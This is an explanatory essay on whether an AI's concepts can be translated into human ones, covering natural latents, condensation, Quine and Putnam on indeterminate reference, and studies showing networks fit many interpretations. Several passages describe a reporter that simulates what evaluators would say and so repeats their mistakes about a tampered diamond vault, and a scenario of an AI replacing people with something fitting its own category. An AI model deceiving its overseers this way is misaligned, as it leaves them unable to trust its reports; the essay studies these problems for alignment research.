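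In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) offer informal evidence for this view, starting with the fact that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. A new word could in principle apply to any of 256 subsets of the eight objects on the table in the earlier example. Each labelled object rules out half of the remaining subsets, so a child who thought them all equally likely would need labels for all eight objects. A child who understands "cube" after one or two examples must already have been considering very few possible meanings. They also cite how much of the structure in neural networks people can interpret, and that engineers have successfully merged separately trained networks.

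The argument from language is weaker when the other mind is a machine, because children and adults have similar brains, and their agreement could come from that similarity rather than from the world. Wentworth and Lorell have proved a theorem that makes no assumption about brains, which is better support, although it covers only part of the hypothesis.

### Two agents, two latent variables

Two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. They assign the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, which could be measurements from two parts of a tank of gas. Each explains the observables with a latent variable, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob, which may differ greatly. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing what Bob's is.

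A latent Λ *mediates* between the observables if they are independent once you know Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

If a die may be biased, its early rolls help you predict its later ones. Once you know the exact bias, the early rolls no longer help, so the bias mediates between the rolls. The theorem assumes that both agents' latents mediate, meaning that each fully explains any connection between X₁ and X₂.

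A latent Λ′ is *redundant* if each observable is enough to determine it:

Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

A bicycle's colour is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, since you can work out the colour from any one patch. A *natural latent* both mediates between the parts of a system and is redundant across them. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives you no further help predicting a distant one.

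The central result is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. When the value of the mediator Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Both equal Λ′, so they always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Λ′ therefore has just one value for each value of Λ, which makes it a function of Λ.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's latent mediates by assumption, so Alice's is a function of Bob's. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, and the two agents have the same concept under different names.

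Alice can get her guarantee only from a natural latent. Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially mediates. Once you know X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so her latent must also be a function of X₂. That makes it redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural.

This half of the theorem is less restrictive in practice than it sounds. It applies when Alice wants a guarantee that holds for every possible Bob, including one who stores raw sensor readings and summarises nothing. Real minds have limited capacity, so a concept could well translate between them without being natural. An evaluator's concept also needs to meet only the redundancy part of the definition. If it does, and the AI's latents mediate, the concept is a function of those latents.

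### Two thousand coin flips

Conditions like these rarely hold exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure how far they fail in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. Let ε_med be the error in mediation and ε_red the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing one observable. Then the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once you know Λ satisfies

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

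In the worked example, Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (the side that came up more often), then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so ε_med is zero. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch will almost always have the same median.

The batches are likely to disagree only if the bias is close to one half. A thousand flips estimate the bias to within about 0.03 either way, so this range covers about 6% of the possible biases, and within it the median is uncertain by roughly one bit. That suggests an error of about 0.06 bits, and the full calculation gives 0.058. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. Since the first batch determines its own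 median exactly, one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits, compared with a true value of about 0.04.

The median is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the batches. If the first batch contains 900 heads, the second will contain about 900 too, and "more heads than tails" doesn't capture this. The batches share nearly four bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one of them. The bias captures all of it, but neither batch reveals the bias exactly. Carol could round the bias to the nearest tenth. Coarser rounding makes the result easier to recover from either batch but leaves more of the connection between the batches unexplained.

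### When there is no natural latent

Sometimes no compromise works well. Take two bits, X₁ and X₂, that are both 0 with probability 3/8, both 1 with probability 3/8, and mismatched in each of the two possible ways with probability 1/8. A redundant variable would need f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) in every case that can occur. All four cases can occur, so f₁(0), f₁(1), f₂(0) and f₂(1) must all be equal. The only redundant variable is therefore a constant, which can't explain why the bits tend to agree.

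Alice might treat X₁ as an original and X₂ as a copy that is wrong 25% of the time. Bob might do the reverse. A third agent might treat both bits as copies of a hidden coin toss, each wrong about 15% of the time. All three agents make identical predictions, and all three latents mediate between the bits. But Bob's latent, X₂, lets you guess Alice's correctly only 75% of the time, so no function translates one into the other.

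An exact natural latent exists only if the observables are independent given some variable that can be determined with certainty from each of them alone. According to *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026), typical distributions do not meet this condition, and neither do bell-shaped ones, apart from degenerate cases. The paper compares the problem with two older measures of what variables have in common. The Gács–Körner measure is the most information that an exactly redundant variable can carry, and the Wyner measure is the least that an exact mediator can carry. For the two bits, these are 0 and about 0.61, while the information the bits share is about 0.19. An exact natural latent requires all three quantities to be equal. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) adds that one per cent of noise is enough to break this equality.

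The theory therefore depends on approximation. It works for the gas because one chunk practically never indicates 10°C while another indicates 20°C. Many everyday concepts look more like the two bits. A fever and a cough both make influenza more likely, but neither is enough to confirm it. If a hundred different tests all bear on the diagnosis, grouping them into two sets of fifty can help, because each set may come close to settling it. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same grouping for a biased die, where treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500 gives a much better bound than treating them as 1,000 separate observables.

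Parts of the approximate theory are unfinished. A weaker kind of natural latent may contain randomness of its own, as long as knowing both observables gives no more information about it than knowing either one. The two researchers announced a proof that an approximate latent of the weaker kind always implies one of the stronger kind in the post that introduced the paper, also called *Natural Latents*, but later withdrew it because of a fatal flaw. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood also refuted a related theorem within weeks of its publication. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) proves a replacement using a different measure of error, though Lorell was not sure it is the right one. The translation theorem still holds, but it is less clear how many real concepts meet its conditions.

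### What Alice and Bob have to agree on

The theorem assumes that the two agents predict the observables identically. Wentworth and Lorell had shown in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) that natural latents can differ completely when the agents agree only approximately. Suppose Alice is almost certain that a channel copies a million random bits perfectly, and Bob is almost certain that its output is unrelated to its input. Each gives the other's theory a probability of one in 2⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would turn either agent's beliefs into the other's. Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he expects the input and output to have nothing in common. Both latents satisfy the conditions for a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit.

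Some readers thought this was appropriate, since one decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain. The disagreement would also be brief, because a single transmission would correct whichever agent was wrong. Wentworth and Lorell partly fixed the problem by finding a way to construct latents whose difference is bounded, though the bound loosens as the number of observables grows.

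The assumption matters most to an evaluator when the AI predicts better than people do. The theorem requires agreement only on the two chosen observables, so a person and an AI could agree about diamonds in plain view and disagree about much else. But they will disagree about the effects of a strange plan, which is where the evaluator most needs a translation between their concepts.

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same observables. Three alignment researchers who reviewed Wentworth's programme in 2023 objected that the theory gives no way to choose these observables. Suppose two particles are either both near +10 or both near −10, each with a small, normally distributed error of the same variance. Either particle's position shows which side both are on, so the side is a natural latent. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its midpoint and the gap between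 the particles. The midpoint shows the side, but the gap is close to zero in both cases and gives no information about it. The midpoint and gap therefore share no information, so the side is no longer a natural latent.

Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which strongly favours dividing the world into patches of space and time. An agent's senses don't normally deliver variables that blend distant patches, and how the agent encodes each patch doesn't affect the result. The reviewers remained doubtful, because the midpoint is a reasonable variable and many small local changes of description can add up to one that isn't local. Other critics have argued that even temperature depends on how an observer groups microscopic states, which physics alone does not determine. Wentworth's reply is convincing for a robot with a camera but less so for a system that learns from text, where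 it is harder to say what the patches are.

Even with agreed observables, the guarantee covers only concepts that those observables nearly determine. Let X₁ and X₂ be two stretches of video from the SmartVault. Each shows whether a diamond *appears* on the screen, so appearance is redundant. If thieves can install a flawless fake, neither stretch shows whether the diamond is really there, so the theorem gives no guarantee about that. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, a reader commented that people often care about things that typical sensors don't nearly determine. Adding observables, such as a scale under the pedestal and a jeweller's inspection, would help as long as each group of observables could settle the question on its own.

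### A translation that nobody can compute

When the theorem does apply, it shows that a translation exists, but not that anyone can find it. The 2023 reviewers gave the extreme example of a one-way function, which scrambles a message in a way that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The scrambled version still contains all the information in the message, so the message is a function of it. An AI whose latent was a scrambled temperature would meet every condition of the theorem, but nobody could read the temperature from it.

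Real networks have no reason to encrypt their beliefs, but milder versions of the problem could arise. The mediating latent might be a network's entire internal state, and the function the theorem guarantees could then be as unreadable as the long list in the "messy" mismatch. Wentworth agreed that the theory had neglected how minds represent their concepts and said this had become the work's main focus. The 2025 paper still guarantees translation only "in principle", and Wentworth and Lorell leave the agents to work out which words refer to which latents. So for some concepts, the theorem supports Christiano's assumption that the map c exists, but it does not show that c is short or that training would find it.

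Bob's latent must contain the information in Alice's, but this doesn't show that their concepts converge, because Bob may never use that information as a separate concept. Wentworth and Lorell offer two intuitive arguments that he often will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates between the inputs, so a system that must pass the information for its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that must cope with the loss of any one input should tend to track it. Neither argument proves that training will produce these representations.

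The reviewers had other complaints, some of which later work has addressed. Several early theorems held only at infinite distance, where even information about the speed of a spinning gear is lost in noise, but the 2025 theorem gives explicit error bounds for finite systems. The reviewers also worried that nobody had run a major experiment almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth had run some simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits, and replied that it is hard to know whether an experiment measures the right thing before the theory is worked out.

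One reader asked how natural latents account for the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle on the floor make three objects, but you can't recover "three" from any one of them. Perhaps "three" is redundant across many collections of three things, but someone must first choose the collections. The example suggests that natural latents may describe temperature and bicycles better than they describe the more abstract concepts that evaluators use.

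### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, while a world-model contains many that fit together. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with whole systems of concepts. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) using the analogy of an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook with any of the relevant tags, and the aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so it is better to put that material in one notebook with both tags than to copy it into two.

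The clerk must always fetch at least as much text as there is information in the answers. An arrangement that achieves this minimum for every set of questions is a perfect condensation. Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same answers correspond. For any set of questions, the notebooks whose tags include every question in the set together contain the same information in both arrangements. A more general theorem covers nearly perfect arrangements. *A summary of condensation* (2026) shows that agreement between natural latents is a special case, in which one notebook contains everything the answers share.

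The same summary gives an example with 36 points on a plane, which fall into four clusters that form two groups. A model with separate latents for the cluster centres, the group centres and the clusters' shape scores well for most sets of points, because even one point gives a fair estimate of where its cluster is. Another model might generate all 36 points from a single block of random numbers, as some neural networks do. It could predict just as well, but it would score badly, because answering a question about one point would require the whole block. A system can therefore predict well without condensing well, and the theorem doesn't cover the concepts of such a system.

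Demski notes that perfect condensation is not always possible, even approximately, and that the theory ignores how much computation is needed. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat asks for more natural examples and explains that concepts should match one to one if those in each system are far enough apart in scale. In a picture of a tree, one latent may describe the tree's overall shape and others its branches. If the branches are not much smaller than the tree, two good systems may divide the information between these latents differently. Each latent in one system would then depend on a small set of latents in the other. An evaluator could still work with this, because a concept that corresponds to three or four of the machine's is much easier to handle than one spread across millions.

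### If the hypothesis fails

Wentworth is not certain that different minds converge on the same concepts. In *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024), Wentworth grants that a network's ontology could in principle be totally different from a person's, with no faithful map between them, but doesn't expect this. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth gives perhaps a 10–20% chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky is basically right to expect alien ontologies, and says that if so, a 99% probability of doom would be reasonable.

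In this argument, people build goal-pursuing AI systems far more powerful than themselves, and human concepts have no faithful translation into those systems' categories. Developers could not then give such a system human values, or even get it to follow instructions reliably, because it could not represent what the instructions mean. A system with the goal of keeping "humans" alive would use its own version of the category, and might replace people with something that fitted it and needed fewer resources. Tools for reading a network's internal state would find only rough correlations with human concepts, and these would break down in new situations. Wentworth calls this version oversimplified. The more realistic fear is that a translation exists but is so long that developers would need extreme precision to instil it.

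If the hypothesis holds, these technical approaches become possible again but remain difficult. Wentworth doesn't expect ordinary machine-learning training to point an AI reliably at a chosen concept, even one the AI already has.

Yudkowsky replied that convergence depends on the kind of concept. Yudkowsky would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an AI, but expects more divergence in concepts about what one can do with things, and the most in concepts that depend on the thinker's own makeup. For example, people call a problem "easy to understand" partly because of how much effort it takes them. An AI might have no general notion of ease, and instead have separate categories for how well each of seven methods works on the problem. Yudkowsky also places human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) among the concepts that depend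 on the thinker's makeup.

A commenter objected that any system that predicts people well is likely to represent what they value, since their behaviour depends on it. Another replied that what people pursue often differs from what they profess, so there may be no coherent set of values to represent. Redundancy makes this dispute more precise. If a person's choices at work and at home each nearly determined the same values, those values would be a function of any latent variables that fully explained the connection between the two sets of choices. If the two sets pointed to different values, an AI could predict both perfectly without containing a single variable for what the person wants.

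## The view that evidence never fixes a single translation

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that more than one translation between two languages will fit all the possible evidence, and that no further fact makes one of them correct. If the same is true of translation between an AI's world-model and a person's, the map c that Christiano and colleagues hoped to find is one of many equally good maps.

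### Rabbits and parts of rabbits

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has learned. A rabbit runs by and somebody says "Gavagai". The linguist tentatively translates this as "rabbit", then tries saying "Gavagai" in other scenes and notes when people agree. But whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. People would accept "Gavagai" on the same occasions whichever of the three it referred to.

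The linguist might point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. Since an ear and a foot are different parts, a "yes" would rule out "rabbit part" as a translation of "gavagai", but only if the linguist has correctly translated the phrase for "is the same as". If that phrase means "belongs to the same animal as", then "yes" is the right answer about parts too. The linguist can keep either translation of "gavagai" by adjusting the translation of other words.

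Quine (1992), in *Pursuit of Truth*, described the evidence more exactly. It starts with observation sentences, such as "It's raining" or "That's a rabbit", which any competent speaker who witnesses the occasion accepts or rejects at once. The range of sensory stimulation that prompts a speaker to accept such a sentence is its affirmative stimulus meaning for that speaker. Stimulation bears on the sentence as a whole, which Quine saw as an advantage because one can study how people use the sentence without first deciding what objects, if any, its words refer to. Similarly, developers who train a reporter can mark "The diamond is on the pedestal" as right or wrong for a given video, but their mark doesn't show which part of the predictor corresponds to "diamond".

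Quine drew two conclusions. The first, the inscrutability of reference, is that evidence never settles what a word refers to. The second, the indeterminacy of translation, is a stronger claim about whole sentences. It holds that two translation manuals could both fit everything speakers are disposed to say, yet translate the same foreign sentence into English sentences that nobody would call equivalent. Quine later acknowledged that the rabbit example supports only the claim about reference. The claim about sentences matters more to an evaluator, who asks whether something is true, but no equally clear example supports it.

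### Three objects in a vault

Quine's favourite argument, according to Reynolds in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, uses a function that assigns a stand-in to every object. For example, the stand-in for each physical object could be the rest of the universe. Under the new interpretation, every name refers to the stand-in for its old bearer, and every predicate applies to the stand-ins for the things it used to apply to. "This rabbit is furry" is then about the whole universe except the rabbit, and "furry" applies to whatever remains of the universe when a furry thing is left out. The sentence is still true in exactly the same circumstances as before.

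In Hilary Putnam's version, the stand-ins are the same objects in a different order. Suppose a vault contains only a diamond, a pedestal and a camera. The pedestal stands in for the diamond, the camera for the pedestal, and the diamond for the camera.

| Word | Ordinary reference | New reference |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | the diamond | the pedestal |
| "the pedestal" | the pedestal | the camera |
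| "the camera" | the camera | the diamond |
| "is precious" | the diamond | the pedestal |
| "is on" | diamond and pedestal, in that order | pedestal and camera, in that order |
| "films" | camera and diamond, in that order | diamond and pedestal, in that order |

"The diamond is on the pedestal" was true and stays true, because "the diamond" now refers to the pedestal, "the pedestal" now refers to the camera, and "is on" now applies only to that pair. "The pedestal is precious" was false and stays false, because it is now about the camera, while "is precious" applies only to the pedestal. "Something precious is on the pedestal" stays true, because the pedestal now counts as precious and "is on" applies to it and the camera.

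In general, if π is the reordering and R is any relation, the new relation holds between π(a) and π(b) exactly when R holds between a and b. Every simple sentence therefore keeps its truth value. So does every sentence built from simple ones with "not", "and", "some" or "every", because π maps exactly one object to each object. Truth values also stay the same in situations that never arise. If a thief removes the diamond from the pedestal, "is on" applies to no pair under either interpretation, and the sentence about the diamond becomes false under both. A few words, such as "is identical to", keep their reference, but every word in the table changes. The eight objects on the table in the earlier example can be ordered in 40,320 ways, 14,833 of which move every object.

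The new interpretation makes no difference to an evaluator who asks only whether sentences are true, because a reporter that used it would say "The diamond is on the pedestal" in exactly the right circumstances. It would matter to someone trying to find the variable for the diamond inside the network and change it. It is also a very special case, because it preserves the truth value of every sentence, including those nobody has checked. Developers can check only some sentences. An interpretation that has to match only those can vary far more, and it may give wrong answers to the rest.

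### Making the labels true

A contributor to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, applied this point to reporters in November 2022. Logicians call a set of sentences satisfiable if some interpretation makes them all true. The contributor described training a reporter as a search for an interpretation that makes people's labelled answers true, where the words refer to things in the predictor's internal state. The search does not reward an interpretation for being the intended one, so if mapping "diamond" to the predictor's representation of eggs made more of the labels true, training would select that mapping.

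Speakers of two human languages can object to a bad translation between them, but a predictor can't object to a reporter's interpretation of it, so only the people who label the reporter's answers can correct it. Their test questions may also miss a bad interpretation. An interpretation that makes a set of sentences true also makes everything that follows logically from them true, so if a bad interpretation fits the training answers, test questions whose answers follow from those can't expose it.

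The contributor accepted that more varied labels would eliminate most accidental matches, but one kind of reporter would survive. It computes what a person would say, then constructs an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes this true. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, the standard logic of "some" and "every", has an interpretation that makes every sentence in it true, and logicians have standard procedures for building one. This reporter meets the requirement to translate from the predictor, yet it repeats people's mistakes just as a human simulator does.

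The argument is a sound objection to the hope that requiring translation would by itself exclude simulators. It is weaker as a prediction about training, because once a reporter has worked out what a person would say, constructing an interpretation adds work without improving its score. The contributor thought training might produce the interpretations without explicitly simulating people, but offered this only as something worth researching. The argument also treats the predictor as if it thought in neat sentences, an idealisation the contributor considered harmless.

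### Networks that fit many explanations

Two studies from 2025 show how much freedom researchers can have in interpreting a network even when they can see every part of it. Both concern causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers choose a map between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. They run the network on two inputs, use the map to transplant one variable's value from one run into the other, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of transplants that give the expected output.

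Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map may be as complicated as necessary, a perfect one exists between a network and any algorithm for the task it performs. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as all possible texts do.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
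- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the activity in a layer identifies the whole input, so a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's answer and then produce activity that makes the network give that answer. Researchers then attribute the map's computation to the network.

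Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps. In one task, a text introduces Juana and Kristi and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to, and a language model has to supply "Juana". The algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to choose one. The researchers tested models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With flexible maps, accuracy was 100% for models of every size before any training, when their weights were random. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters ever learned the task. The largest began to learn it around step 3,000 of its training, but the most flexible map fitted that model almost perfectly at every stage. In a simpler task, comparing pairs of numerical inputs, a flexible map reached over 80% accuracy on an untrained network.

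These results go beyond the theorem, since the untrained networks could not perform the task. But the maps had limits in practice. Accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that copies the first input, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map with too little capacity. More importantly, a map's accuracy was low on names that did not appear in its training data.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough that they could list explanations exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They then looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that could do the job alone, and found 85 that made no errors. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates such as "and" and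 "or", for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one explanation by the circuit method. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decrease was no longer significant beyond four gates. A large language model has vastly more neurons but also has to do vastly more with them, so it is hard to extrapolate from these results. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network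 that tells handwritten zeros from ones, which suggests that the problem is not confined to logic gates.

The rival explanations match on the network's output but differ on its intermediate steps. This is a problem for an evaluator, because "the camera has been tampered with" is an intermediate step in forecasting the video. The two studies show that passing the standard tests is not enough to establish what view a network has about tampering, though they don't show that it lacks a definite view.

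### Simpler maps

The obvious remedy is to restrict the map, because the more freedom it has, the more labels developers need. Suppose a predictor has a million internal features unrelated to the question, each of which is on in a random half of the videos, and people label 20 videos. Each feature has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching all 20 labels, so roughly one irrelevant feature will fit by luck. With 40 labels, the chance that any of them fits falls to about one in a million. But if a reporter may also use pairs of features, answering "yes" when exactly one of the two is on, around 480,000 of the roughly 500 billion pairs will fit 20 labels by luck.

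Evidence from Sutter and colleagues supports a restriction of this kind. When they allowed only linear maps, which can rotate a layer's activity but not bend it, accuracy was nearly perfect only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. However, they could not justify the restriction in general. Other researchers have found concepts that networks store in non-linear form, which a linear map would miss. The linear maps also sometimes did better than the model itself, so even these maps may have learned part of the task.

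Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can determine which explanation is correct, and ask whether one should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it uses one more neuron than its rival. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Preferring simplicity helps by excluding the wildest interpretations, but it is less effective against a simple interpretation that is systematically wrong, such as one that maps "The diamond is on the pedestal" to the diamond's appearance on the screen. Testing on new cases, as with the unseen names, would expose a memorised map but not this one.

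### Natural properties

David Lewis answered Putnam by arguing that some properties are better candidates than others for what a word means. The better candidates are more natural, meaning that they mark real similarities between things rather than grouping them arbitrarily. Lewis took the properties of fundamental physics to be perfectly natural and ranked others by how long a definition they need in those terms. On his view, a word refers to the most natural property that fits people's use of it reasonably well. In a larger world than the three-object vault, a random reordering would make "diamond" apply to an arbitrary collection of things, such as some spoons, clouds and a newspaper, and Lewis's principle would rule out that interpretation.

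Putnam objected that Lewis's principle is only more theory. If somebody says "Words refer to natural properties", a permutation can reinterpret "refer" and "natural" along with everything else, and the sentence remains true. Lewis replied that the principle constrains reference by being true, whether or not anybody states it. In practice, if developers taught a reporter to agree that "diamond" names a natural kind, they would only add another labelled sentence. To use Lewis's principle, they would have to build a measure of naturalness into training, perhaps as a penalty, but they wouldn't need to state the principle to the reporter.

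The principle works well for diamonds. Diamond has a short definition in terms of carbon atoms, each bonded to four others, while "looks like a diamond to a person watching this camera" involves optics, electronics and human vision. The principle is less helpful for "safe" or "in control". Either property takes a very long definition in physical terms, and "seems safe to the evaluator" might take no longer. The rabbit example is in between. Whole rabbits seem more natural than arbitrary chunks of rabbit, but it's less obvious that they are more natural than stages in a rabbit's life.

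### Where a term came from

Another reply appeals to history. A common view in the philosophy of language is that "Neptune" refers to Neptune because astronomers gave the planet that name and speakers have passed it on. The current structure of a description may not be enough to determine what it refers to, since an unlabeled model of the solar system could pass for an old-fashioned model of an atom.

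The Alignment Forum contributor therefore suggested interpreting a predictor while it trains, starting when the network is simple enough to understand completely. If developers know that the next batch of data will teach it about cats, they can watch for the part of the network that begins to respond to cats and track it as the network grows. The contributor allowed that the network's categories might later change as radically as those of a science during a scientific revolution, but hoped that no single change would be too abrupt for developers to follow.

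A feature's causal history does rule out some interpretations. If eggs played no part in forming a feature, it would be odd to say that the feature represents eggs. But in the training videos, every diamond that affected the predictor did so through light, a lens and an image. The diamond and the image are both part of the resulting feature's causal history, so that history alone doesn't show which of them the feature represents. Rabbits and their undetached parts raise the same difficulty, since nobody has ever seen one without the other.

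### From computation to belief

The linguist in Quine's story has only behaviour to go on. Donald Davidson, who held that interpreters should assume speakers are mostly right (the principle of charity), also worked from behaviour alone. Lewis allowed more evidence in a 1974 reply to Davidson, imagining that we knew every physical fact about a man called Karl and asking how to work out from them what Karl believes, desires and means. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) adapts the question to AI. The aim is to derive a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or having the goal that it be hot, from its computational facts (including its weights, activity, inputs, outputs and history) and relevant facts about its environment.

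A list of active concepts doesn't show what attitudes a system has. A system in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even a complete proposition could be the content of a belief, a goal or a supposition. Chalmers proposes a "thought logging" system that would record a system's most significant attitudes over time, such as a goal of winning at chess followed by an 80% credence that a certain queen move will win. Some entries might need new notation, because our languages may have no sentences for them.

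According to Chalmers, most theories of how states get their content rely on an information principle, a use principle, or both. On the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be those of training. On the use principle, a state represents whatever the behaviour it drives is directed at. Chalmers notes that the information principle works well for perception but less well for concepts such as addition or democracy, while the use principle handles abstract concepts better but often leaves open many possibilities for what a state represents.

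Experiments on networks can combine the two. Researchers trained a network to play the board game Othello, found activity that indicated a black tile on a particular square, and altered it to indicate a white one. The network then made moves that suited a white tile, which is better evidence than a correlation alone. In another experiment, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised flying to Rome to see the tower. But when given the opening "Rome has a tower called", it did not supply "the Eiffel Tower". By the use principle, it seems to have had only part of the belief.

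Chalmers acknowledges that nobody has a complete theory of content, and that it isn't obvious whether one is possible. Access to the inside of a network excludes some interpretations that behaviour leaves open, but not all of them. The studies by Sutter and colleagues and Méloux and colleagues show this, since those researchers could observe and alter every neuron. The Alignment Forum contributor proposed using human judgement here, by training reporters on what experts say about parts of a network, starting with small parts. This training would favour reporters that use the predictor's structure, but they would also learn the experts' systematic mistakes.

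The Alignment Research Center plans to check whether the usual reason for a prediction still applies, so nobody has to say which variable means "diamond". This plan may still face the problem, because it needs a way to decide when two reasons are the same. If a network has thousands of acceptable explanations, two runs might share a mechanism under one explanation but not under another.

### Answers that hold under every reading

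Evaluators may not need a unique translation if they can find out when the choice of translation changes the answer. In 1763 nobody knew that "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose an AI of that time predicts that a procedure will turn a lump of jadeite into nephrite, and its owners, who would value only jadeite if they knew the difference, ask whether the jade will still be in the vault. The answer is yes if "jade" means either mineral, but no if it means only jadeite. The Alignment Forum contributor suggested that a reporter should test each answer under every way people might refine their categories, and add a warning when the results vary widely.

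This turns some of the indeterminacy into useful information. However, the contributor feared that a very capable predictor would set off warnings almost everywhere, and that refusing every plan with a warning would leave the AI no more capable than the experts overseeing it. The warnings also depend on which refinements the reporter considers. If these include "jade until next Thursday and water afterwards", almost no answer about next Friday will hold under every reading.

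### What the replies assume about naturalness

Excluding that refinement requires a view about which categories are natural, as does every other reply to Quine and Putnam. A limit on complexity assumes a set of basic terms, because the length of a definition depends on which terms it can use without defining them. Restricting maps to linear ones assumes that networks store the relevant categories along straight directions in their activity. Lewis's reply assumes that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and an evaluator who relies on it must also assume that "safe" is more natural than "seems safe".

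The appeal to history assumes that one link in a long causal chain, the diamond rather than its image, is the natural thing for a feature to represent. Methods that use a network's internal structure assume there is a natural way to divide its activity into parts and to decide when two mechanisms are the same. Chalmers's two principles need a similar assumption, since any state carries information about countless conditions and any action is compatible with countless goals. Natural latents would provide a measurable standard for some of these choices, but only for concepts that meet their conditions.

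## Whether a set of concepts could be untranslatable

Quine argued that too many translations fit the evidence. The opposite case, in which no translation fits, would be worse for an evaluator, because developers could not train a direct translator with any method. Davidson (1974) argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that nobody can make sense of a complete failure of translation. He also argued that when only part of a language resists translation, no evidence can force us to conclude that the speakers differ from us in their concepts rather than their beliefs.

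Davidson tied conceptual schemes to languages. If someone can translate between two languages, their speakers may share a scheme, so schemes differ only where translation fails. The failure is total if no significant range of sentences can be translated into the other language, and partial if some sentences can be and others can't.

### Davidson against total failure

A quick argument against the possibility of a total failure of translation is that any evidence that we could not interpret an activity at all would equally be evidence that the activity wasn't speech. Davidson accepted the conclusion but found the argument unsatisfactory because it comes close to stipulating that a language is something we can translate. The link between speech and belief gives the conclusion more support. To assert that perseverance keeps honour bright, a person must intend to be taken as believing exactly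 that, and it is hard to see how we could attribute so precise a belief to someone whose words we couldn't translate.

One might try to identify an untranslatable language by way of an intermediate one. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. If they told us so, we would start to wonder whether we had translated Saturnian correctly.

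Anyone who defends the idea of untranslatable conceptual schemes therefore needs a way to identify a scheme without mentioning translation. The usual test relies on a division between scheme and content. It defines a scheme as whatever organises, or fits, something neutral outside all schemes, such as the world or raw experience. Davidson called this division a dogma of empiricism and argued against both the organising and the fitting versions.

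You organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it. If someone told you to organise the closet itself without moving them, you wouldn't know what to do. A language that organises the world must likewise pick out things in it, and two languages that organise the same things have enough in common for us to compare them. Experience also has to consist of events, such as losing a button or feeling warm, and a language that sorts those events must be very like ours.

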